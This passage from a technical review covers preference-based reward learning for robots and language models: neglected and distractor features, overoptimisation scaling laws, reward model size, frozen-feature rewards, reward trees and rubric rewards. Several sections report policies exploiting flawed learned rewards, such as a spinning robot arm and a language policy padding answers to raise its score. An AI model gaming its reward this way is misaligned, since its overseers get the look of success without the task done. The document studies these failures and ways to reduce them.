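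For the one driver whose accuracy did not improve, the best route under the expanded reward was no longer safe. A learned feature can therefore add an error as well as fix an omission. The method also requires considerable effort from the person, since 100 comparisons is more than six times the number that each method used in the golf study. The team chose the questions using only the hand-made features, so the questions did not target what was missing. Choosing new questions as the learned feature develops might reduce the number needed, but Katz and colleagues left this to future work.

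### Asking about features that the teacher neglected

A feature can be in the model and still have the wrong weight because the person paid little attention to it while teaching. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on the laptop and forget to keep the cup away from other people. The model has enough capacity, but the resulting behaviour can look the same as if the feature were missing.

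*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons to fill this kind of gap. Its method uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught well and which they neglected, and a language model to identify which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and sets those for the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then asks the person to compare the two paths it expects to be most informative, which tend to differ in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

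In simulations with two kitchen and desk scenes, this method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two neglected features. If the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and had to relearn it.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task, with and without the adjusted estimates and the explanations. Each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers supplied the correct feature sorting and told participants what to value. The study therefore tested the questions but did not test whether the robot can detect neglect or learn a person's own preferences.

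Comparisons were physically much easier than guiding the arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants who made comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, while a separate group who gave corrective demonstrations rated it at 31.7. The comparison group rated overall workload at 17.4 and the demonstration group rated it at 24.2, but with 12 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

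Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. If people attend only to the neglected feature, the robot cannot learn from their answers how to trade it off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the weight on that feature kept growing relative to the others. Merker and colleagues suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but have not yet tested when to do so.

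## Spurious features and overoptimisation in flexible reward models

A reward model can learn to reward something the person doesn't care about, even when its input includes every relevant property. A model with more capacity can represent more reward functions that fit the comparisons but differ on other behaviour. Comparisons held out from the same recordings can't show which of these functions the model has learned.

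### Why policies find the errors

Suppose a robot feeds a patient, and x is the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front of it and negative behind it. The true reward is −|x|. In nearly every recorded attempt the robot approaches from the front, so x is almost never negative, and a learned reward of −x fits the recordings about as well as the true one. The two rewards are equal in front of the mouth, but ten centimetres behind it the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. A policy trained on −x therefore keeps moving the spoon in the same direction after it reaches the mouth.

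A distractor feature, which doesn't affect the true reward, causes a similar problem. Suppose the true reward is z₁ and a distractor z₂ equals z₁ throughout the data. Every reward w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then makes the same predictions on this data. Gradient descent from zero learns 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, because both weights receive the same gradient at every step. If the policy can raise z₂ to 10 with z₁ at −1, it scores 4.5 under the learned reward, while the best behaviour in the data, with both features at 1, scores only 1.

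Random errors are also enough to mislead a policy. Suppose the best reward in the region that the data cover is 2, and the data leave out 200 grid squares whose true reward is 0. If the learned reward of each of these squares has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 99% chance that at least one scores above 2. Training the policy to maximise the learned reward then steers it towards the square with the largest error, even though the typical error is modest.

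### Three robot tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that predict new comparisons well but produce bad policies when used for training. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They recorded a policy trained on the true reward while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label every comparison, without noise. The reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.

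With the largest set, of 52,326 comparisons, the results were as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies maximised the learned rewards well. In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward had a return of only 3.4 under it. The fault was therefore in the learned reward and not in the policy's training.

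As in the spoon example, the feeding robot brought the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a reward that rose slightly with joint speed. Spinning moves the joints much faster than in the recordings, so even this slight slope adds up to a large reward.

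More comparisons helped much in only one of the three tasks. Increasing them from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in feeding from 6% to 60%, but in Reacher only from 4% to 10% and in itch scratching from 0% to 1%. The comparisons are all the possible pairs among 40 recordings in the small set and 324 in the large one, so the amount of new information grew less than the number of comparisons. With noiseless answers, a sorting algorithm could have ranked the 324 recordings using about 2,300 comparisons, and the other 50,000 could have been inferred from that ranking.

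Distractors caused much of the poor performance in Reacher. Eight of its 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, are distractors, meaning they have no effect on the true reward. Removing all eight improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of them in. Removing distractors didn't help in feeding, because the network misused a relevant feature, the signed distance to the mouth. Itch scratching failed even with no distractors, no noise and a larger network. Success rose sharply only when the team added a feature indicating whether the robot had just scratched properly.

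Noisy answers made the policies worse, while the reward models' validation accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

Two obvious remedies also failed. In the first, the team trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's, and penalised the policy for behaviour that looked unfamiliar. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so it gave the policy a second function to exploit, and performance got worse. In the second, the team spent 50 rounds comparing the latest policy's behaviour with the existing recordings and refitting the reward. The reward model's accuracy remained very high, but the policies were still poor. Collecting new comparisons during training had worked better for Christiano and colleagues in Pong, so it may or may not help.

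### What became of the capacity result

The abstract of an early version of the paper by Tien and colleagues listed larger model capacity as one of the causes of these failures. The final abstract lists only distractors, noisy preferences and inputs that omit relevant features. The text now makes the weaker claim that a larger reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

The results are too mixed to support the original claim. With 52,326 comparisons, policies for the feeding task improved steadily as the reward network grew. In Reacher they improved at first, then became worse than with the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse, but their validation accuracy also tended to fall, so a developer could detect this ordinary overfitting without training a policy.

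One measurement does fit the original claim. Tien and colleagues computed the distance between learned and true rewards with a metric that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, so equivalent rewards are at distance 0. They computed it on both the recorded behaviour and the behaviour that policy training produced.

| Reward network | Distance on recorded behaviour | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
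|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network matched the true reward better on the data but worse where the policy went. In three of four other comparisons, the policy trained on the larger network's reward also strayed further from the recorded behaviour. We would expect this if extra capacity adds functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere, but the evidence is limited and comes from small networks. For Reacher's 13 inputs, the two networks in the table would have about 10,000 and 135,000 parameters.

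### Training a second policy on the same reward

When a policy and a reward model are trained together, the policy can end up behaving well even though the reward model describes the task poorly, because the reward only had to guide the policy from one stage of training to the next. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* tests for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

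In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers fitted rewards to 2,000 synthetic comparisons while varying how long the first policy trained between rounds. Longer training produced better first policies but worse second ones. This is probably because a policy that soon runs well fills the data with fast running, so few comparisons show the transition from flailing to running, which a new policy has to go through. The true reward was simple, depending only on forward speed and a small penalty for effort.

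Tien and colleagues used the same task with their recordings of partly random behaviour. The reward they fitted to 780 comparisons scored the poor policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, but the reward fitted to 52,326 comparisons ranked the two correctly. Their data included bad, middling and good running at every dataset size. The two experiments differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of coverage, but together they suggest that a network can learn this reward when the data show the whole range of behaviour.

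The fragility paper illustrates the random errors described above with a grid world that has an inner and an outer room. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first policy seldom visits the outer room, so the data barely constrain the rewards there. When the reward came from one network, almost half of the second policies did substantially worse than the first, because the network had by chance given high rewards to some squares in the outer room. When the reward was the average of five networks, every second policy did at least as well as the first. In the earlier example with 200 squares, averaging five networks with independent errors would cut the chance of a misleading square from 99% to below 0.1%. Averaging does not remove an error that all five networks share, such as a preference for fast joints that comes from the data.

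### Comparisons that separate the features

If a distractor and a relevant feature always occur together, the direct remedy is to compare behaviours in which one occurs without the other. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid tasks to study this problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water is still only at the goal. A reward model may therefore reward still water, which the agent can get anywhere by standing still.

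Their method keeps a ranked list of recordings. It repeatedly picks the recording whose place in the list would reveal most about the network's weights, asks the person enough questions to find that place, and infers how the recording compares with all the others. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. In a version where the goal was nearly always in one spot during training but not in testing, the return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. Most of the difference came from fewer runs learning the wrong goal altogether. Two standard ways of choosing questions often did no better than choosing them at random.

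There were only five runs per task, the answers contained little noise, and every method did badly on one of the tasks. The method also chooses among existing recordings, so if none shows still water away from the goal, no question can separate the two features.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Evidence from language models supports the opposite conclusion about size. The first came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were all from the GPT-3 family. When they optimised against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

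Let d be the square root of the divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score followed two curves, one for choosing the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In the first curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gain is 1. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to the best of about 1,400 answers and raises the gain to 1.25. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

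As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, so policies could be optimised further against larger reward models and reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for this effect, but Aouad and colleagues later supplied one. Penalising divergence worked no better than stopping early.

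The decline after the peak suggests that the learned reward has more than simple random error. Suppose it equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of learned reward brings 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but does not fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that a fall in the gold score requires either a different kind of noise or a different kind of error. One such error is a distractor that stops tracking quality once the policy optimises for it.

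Answer length is the best-known spurious feature in text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Smaller models, and models kept close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

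### Reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared much larger reward models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They trained them on 82,000 pairs of answers, about 46,000 of them from human-annotated collections. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 92.0% for the smallest model to 95.2% for the largest. They then used each reward model to train the same policy, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

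The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Its lead was clearest when the scoring discounted style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored much higher without that correction than with it, because it had raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest, although this stage of training used no mathematics prompts. Results on programming tests differed by less than 1%.

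Training against the smallest reward model tended to collapse. With only a divergence penalty, training was useful for 350 steps. Two more techniques, one of which squeezed extreme rewards into a fixed range, extended this to 950. The last of these techniques raised the ordinary ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8, so part of the apparent gain was style. With the largest reward model, a different policy trained stably without any of these techniques.

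Size was one of several protections. Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues used only prompts from the reward model's own training data. They also added pairs in which a stronger language model had written the bad answer and a weaker one the good answer, with the stated aim of making the comparisons harder. Such pairs also weaken the link between polished writing and quality, much as a recording of still water away from the goal would weaken the link between still water and the goal in the grid tasks.

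### More accurate judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges that state in words which of two stories is better. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where votes decided which was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each smaller judge trained a policy by repeatedly choosing between two of the policy's new stories, and the gold judge rated the results on an Elo scale.

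Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With judges that gave their verdict immediately, the five best snapshots of a policy with 4 billion parameters had an average rating of 1467 when the judge was the same size, 1513 when it had 8 billion parameters and 1630 when it had 14 billion. The gap between 1467 and 1630 means that the gold judge would prefer the story from the policy trained with the largest judge about 72% of the time. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

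At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. A 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be responsible.

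The same thing happened during the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters at several stages, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the more accurate final version did.

One run clearly showed overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies also peaked earlier under the reasoning judges, around step 130 for the policy with 8 billion parameters, compared with step 320 for the one with 4 billion. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one, so the effect of policy size seems to depend on the judge and the training method.

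### Why the results on size differ

The robot networks started from random weights, while the language reward models started from pretrained ones. A language model with 72 billion parameters has both more capacity and better pretrained features than one with 7 billion. It may already represent whether an argument is correct, in which case a modest number of comparisons can teach it to reward correctness instead of length. In Reacher, a larger network could combine the same 13 inputs in more ways, but it had no pretrained features and had to learn which combinations mattered from the recordings alone. The language results therefore support using larger pretrained models, but they don't show that added flexibility is harmless by itself.

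The comparisons also covered the language policies' behaviour better than the rob.ot policies'. The robot policies learned from scratch and could reach any speed or position that the simulator allowed. A language policy can already write competently when training starts, and its early answers resemble those in the comparisons. Developers then limit how far it drifts, how long it trains or which prompts it is given. Gao and colleagues still saw gold scores fall when they optimised long enough, so a larger reward model delays overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it.

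Judging results with a gold model may make larger proxy reward models look better than they are. Suppose the gold model gives credit for length that people would not. A larger proxy copies the gold model more closely, including this mistake. The policy then writes longer answers and the gold score rises, so measured overoptimisation falls, although people might like the answers less. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues both used proxies from the same model family as the gold model, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

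Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their checks give reason to take it seriously. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. When a different, much larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the policy whose judge answered immediately in 42 pairs, which is close to an even split. The mathematics result in *Nemotron-Cascade* avoids the problem because those answers are right or wrong whoever judges them, but it is a side effect of training and doesn't measure what people prefer. None of these experiments on size had people rate the trained policies.

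Both kinds of experiment support Malik and colleagues' claim that test accuracy is a poor way to choose among reward models that are already good. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score did not always produce the best policy, and the robot tasks had the same problem at accuracies above 98%.

Most plausibly, extra capacity helps when pretraining or broad data lead the model to the relevant features, and can hurt when neither does. Nobody has tested this directly. A suitable experiment would train small and large networks, with and without pretraining, on the same comparisons with a known distractor added, then score the resulting policies by a true reward that does not come from a network.

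### Whether a linear reward is safer

A linear reward can make both mistakes in the opening examples. The learned reward −x is linear, and so is the one that splits its weight between a relevant feature and a distractor. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that the network's reward changed at a nearly constant rate with the signed distance to the mouth, so the network behaved like a linear model where the true reward bends. The network could have represented the bend, but the recordings contained too little information for it to learn to do so. A weighted sum that included the signed distance could not have represented the bend with any amount of data.

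Correlated features also make linear weights unreliable. If a distractor has a correlation of ρ with a relevant feature, the variance of its fitted weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. That factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and about 50 when ρ is 0.99. More data shrink the distractor's weight towards zero if the model can represent the true reward. Otherwise, the distractor may permanently keep some weight as a proxy for whatever the model leaves out. A flexible model with good coverage would not have that problem.

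A linear reward rules out some errors. It can't give a high reward to one odd combination of features while giving low rewards to everything around it, as the single networks did in the outer room of the grid. Its mistakes are also easier to see. A designer who finds a positive weight on joint speed can ask why it is there and delete the feature. However, Tien and colleagues greatly improved a deep network by deleting such features from its input, so much of the protection comes from choosing the inputs well, which can be done for either kind of model.

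A linear reward is therefore safer when all its features are relevant and each feature's effect keeps the same sign over the whole range the policy can reach. It isn't enough for the sign to hold over the range in the recordings, because the policy will keep pushing each feature for as long as that increases the reward. For the feeding robot, a designer could check this before training by asking whether the person would still want the spoon to move backwards once it had reached the mouth.

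## Simple rewards built on learned features

A deep network can compute the features while a simple function, usually a weighted sum, combines them into a reward. In 2000, Ng and Russell had already used a weighted sum of nonlinear features, but a designer had to choose those features by hand. A network can instead learn them, often from far more data than is available about preferences.

### The last layer of a language reward model

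The usual language reward model, with its linear head, has this form. If h(x, y) lists the values in the last hidden layer for a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = w\cdot h(x, y)$$

This is linear in h but highly nonlinear in the text. Suppose a person likes detail only if an answer is correct. A wrong answer is worth 0 if it is brief and −1 if it is detailed, because the detail makes it more misleading. A correct answer is worth 2 if it is brief and 3 if it is detailed. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and d be 1 for a detailed one. Detail adds 1 in one case and subtracts 1 in the other, so no weighted sum of c and d fits. But if the last hidden layer contains c, d and a unit that computes max(0, c + d − 1), the head can use

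$$r = 2c - d + 2\max(0,\; c + d - 1)$$

which gives all four values exactly. The head only adds things up, because an earlier layer has already computed the interaction.

If no such unit exists, fine-tuning can create one. With frozen layers, the head can only reweight the features the network already computes, so two answers with the same values in h get the same reward, no matter how many comparisons distinguish them. But freezing the layers also makes fitting the head a convex problem, and each answer has to pass through the network only once.

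### 100,000 rewards from 66 comparisons

Freezing the features makes it fast to test many rewards. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) learned 64 features from 12 ranked recordings of each of five Atari games. They trained the feature network to predict the ranking, the player's action, the next state and the time between two states, and to reconstruct the screen. They then froze it and put a linear reward on top, so each recording's return depends only on the weights and its feature totals. Once those totals are known, computing all 12 returns for a new set of weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues sampled 100,000 sets of weights, favouring those that fit the 66 pairwise rankings well, in about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method had to train a policy for each candidate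 reward, which took more than ten hours.

Policies trained on the average sampled reward outscored the best recording in all five games. In three of them, they also outscored policies trained on a deep reward that used the same recordings without freezing any layers. In Breakout, for example, they scored 391, compared with 221 for the deep-reward policies and 32 for the best recording.

The samples also show how uncertain a policy's return is. Brown and colleagues used them to assess policies that did nothing, which can earn a high learned reward simply by making the game last longer:

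| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile identifies the useless policy. In Breakout, it makes the good policy look much riskier than the useless one, probably because no recording had shown such successful play. Adding one ranked recording of each policy corrected this. A low 5th percentile is therefore a sign that a behaviour is unfamiliar, but not necessarily that it is bad.

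All the sampled rewards share the same 64 features. If those features omit something relevant, every sampled reward omits it too, and the percentiles do not reflect the omission.

### Small models on stored embeddings

A language model's internal representation of a text, called an embedding, can serve as the frozen features. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) stored embeddings with 2,048 values from a language model with 2 billion parameters. They then trained small nonlinear models on these embeddings, either boosted decision trees or a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters. Training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000 took 8 seconds for the trees and 28 seconds for the network on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter model took 79 minutes on a graphics card, even though they updated only a small set of added weights.

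The experiments used existing reward models in place of people and varied the number of comparisons, from 500 to 10,000, and the share of wrong labels, from about 5% to 45%. The small models always beat a fine-tuned GPT-2. They matched or beat the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model when labels were few or very noisy, and they matched it throughout on harmlessness data. They did worse on helpfulness data, where the fine-tuned model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

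These results are consistent with a tradeoff between estimation and approximation error. When the data is poor, changing the features helps little, and a small model has fewer ways to fit the noise. With good data, the frozen features limit what the model can learn. The small models are nonlinear, so they can combine the embedding's values in new ways, but they can't recover information about the text that the embedding lost.

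The low compute requirement also allows much larger experiments. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 models in under a day to check earlier findings that averaging several reward models reduces overoptimisation. Averaging helped in their tests too, though less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. They acknowledge that falling computing costs may eventually remove the reason to use frozen embeddings.

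### One set of features, different weights for each person

If people disagree, a single reward model learns an average that may suit nobody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person h a separate weight vector over shared features:

$$r_h(x, y) = w_h\cdot\phi(x, y)$$

The training data identifies which rater made each comparison, and the model learns the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new person, it freezes the features and learns only that person's weights.

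The team at Google DeepMind tested this with a language model of 2 billion parameters and about 61,000 pairs of answers. They simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different people. The model had to learn its own features without being given these properties. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of their other choices.

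An ordinary reward model with a refitted last layer did no better than the same model without adaptation. The two designs are equally linear in the person's weights, so the difference comes from how they learned the features. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, their average preference for length is zero, and a model that ignores who made each comparison gains little from computing length. Refitting the last layer can't add a feature that the model didn't learn in training. More flexible ways of adapting to a person also did badly, probably because ten comparisons are too few to fit their parameters.

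The simulation gave this design an advantage, since the simulated people's true preferences were weighted sums without noise. A harder test replaced the simulated people with existing reward models that had different preferences. After the team removed examples on which nearly all of these models agreed, the design matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The design could represent someone who likes detail only in correct answers, but only if one of the shared features captured that combination.

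Barreto and colleagues also show that collecting more comparisons from the same raters can't make up for having too few raters. For a fixed total number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person.

### Interactions as branches

A reward tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, and gives every case that reaches the same leaf the same reward. In the tower example, the first test could be whether friction is high and the second whether there is a tower. A tower then gets a reward of 2 when friction is low and −2 when it is high. Bewley and Lecue (2021) introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* and tried it with both synthetic and human feedback.

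Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, compared improved trees with deep networks on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 synthetic comparisons among 200 flights. The table shows median regret over ten runs, where 0 is as good as training on the true reward and 1 is as bad as flying at random:

| Task | Deep network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
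| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees did slightly worse, but they had only about 20 leaves, so a person could read all of them. The gap was largest in the first task, where the true reward was linear. A tree can only approximate a slope with steps, so it suits thresholds better. One tree for the chasing task learned to penalize flying below an altitude of 50 heavily, and the aircraft broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But it missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It also used features that didn't affect the true reward.

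Each leaf's reward can be traced to the comparisons behind it. The low-altitude leaf drew on 30 moments from four flights. The synthetic judge made 49 comparisons between flights that had entered this leaf and flights that had entered the neighbouring one, and it always preferred the flight that had stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

Trees can represent interactions but may fail to find them. The algorithm adds one test at a time and stops when no single test improves the tree's predictions. If the data contain equal numbers of tower comparisons at low and high friction, neither friction nor the tower predicts anything by itself, so the tree would stop growing before combining them.

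### Weights on named qualities

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, made the features readable as well as the function that combines them. They asked a language model to score each answer on 13 qualities, including factuality, readability and whether it gave enough detail. Logistic regression on human comparisons then set the weights. They compared this compositional model with a standard reward model that fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter language model. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and another language model, Claude 2, compared the choice with a random answer from the same set:

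| Reward model | Win rate, assistant dialogues | Win rate, online questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scores from GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Compositional, scores from the 3-billion-parameter model | 74% | 58% |
| Standard | 59% | 56% |

With the same language model, the compositional design did clearly better than the standard reward model on dialogues, but the difference on online questions was within the margin of error. It also seemed less prone to overoptimisation. When another reward model supplied the true reward, the true and learned scores diverged later and by less than with the standard model, though no people rated the chosen answers. Two compositional models fitted to separate data agreed closely once each had more than about 500 comparisons, because random differences between data sets have little effect when there are only 14 coefficients to fit.

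A weighted sum of the qualities gives invented detail the same credit as accurate detail, as one of the paper's examples shows. In response to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa, one answer correctly named Leonardo da Vinci, while another invented a painter and dated the picture to the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave both the same score for detail, 1.90. With weights of 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality, the false answer gets 0.45 for its detail and 0.05 for its factuality score of 0.28. A correct but brief answer, with scores of −0.57 for detail and 1.69 for factuality, would get a total of 0.18 on these two qualities, though the other qualities could reverse that order.

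Readable weights can also mislead when a quality's name doesn't match its scale. With the smaller scorer, the largest weight was +0.42 on "fail-to-consider-context", which seems to reward a fault. But better answers get higher scores on this quality in the published examples, so a high score evidently means that the answer did consider context.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, conclude that people's preferences between texts contain interactions. They added four measured features to language reward models: length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt. Their formula also includes products of these features with the model's hidden values. For the best model, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a chosen answer outscores a rejected one) rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

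The experiment doesn't establish that interactions caused the improvement. Added separately, the four features raised the score by 0.03, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05, a total of 0.16, but adding all four together raised it by only 0.10. Oprea and Bâra emphasise that the joint gain is larger than any single one, but features whose effects add up would produce the same pattern. They also note that each feature alone barely distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. That is consistent with interactions, but the gains could also come from the extra parameters or from differences in training. Training the same model without the products would test the claim, but they don't report doing so.

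### Rubrics and the return of the weighted sum

Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer, to train language models. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of its verdicts. These verdicts are the features, and developers often don't fit the weights to data. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can verify the answer.

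Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared adding up verdicts on separate criteria with making one overall judgement. Language models used reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. In the first method, the judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the verdicts were combined using fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Each method was used to train a policy with 7 billion parameters.

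Both methods improved on the starting model, and the overall judgement did best. Compared with a score given without any rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a science one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle. The same judge model scored the medical answers in training and testing, a problem the multiple-choice science benchmark avoids.

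One of their sample rubrics shows how summing points can rank answers wrongly. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses all the patient's data and recommends the full 780 meets one essential and one important criterion, so it earns 1.7 of the 5.3 available points. An answer that only recommends 150 earns 1.0. The dangerous answer scores higher, although a correct calculation is worth little if the advice that follows is unsafe. A judge who reads the whole rubric can take this into account.

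However, the experiment doesn't show that interactions explain the difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The overall judgement allows ten levels, while each criterion in the sum is either met or not. The judge can also consider qualities that the rubric omits. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the medical score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the exact priorities seem to have mattered little.

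Later work has kept separate verdicts but changed how they combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. It instead groups criteria so that those in a group count only if the answer meets all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Each essential criterion therefore interacts with everything else in the reward. In the bicarbonate example, the gate gives the dangerous answer zero. It also gives zero to the bare recommendation of 150, because the calculation is labeled essential too, so the gate works well only if the criteria are labeled well. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph for each question that records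 which criteria depend on others.

Even a plain sum of scores may not weigh the criteria as intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad answers more sharply on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much under equal weights. Converting each score to a yes or no fixes the imbalance but produces many ties.

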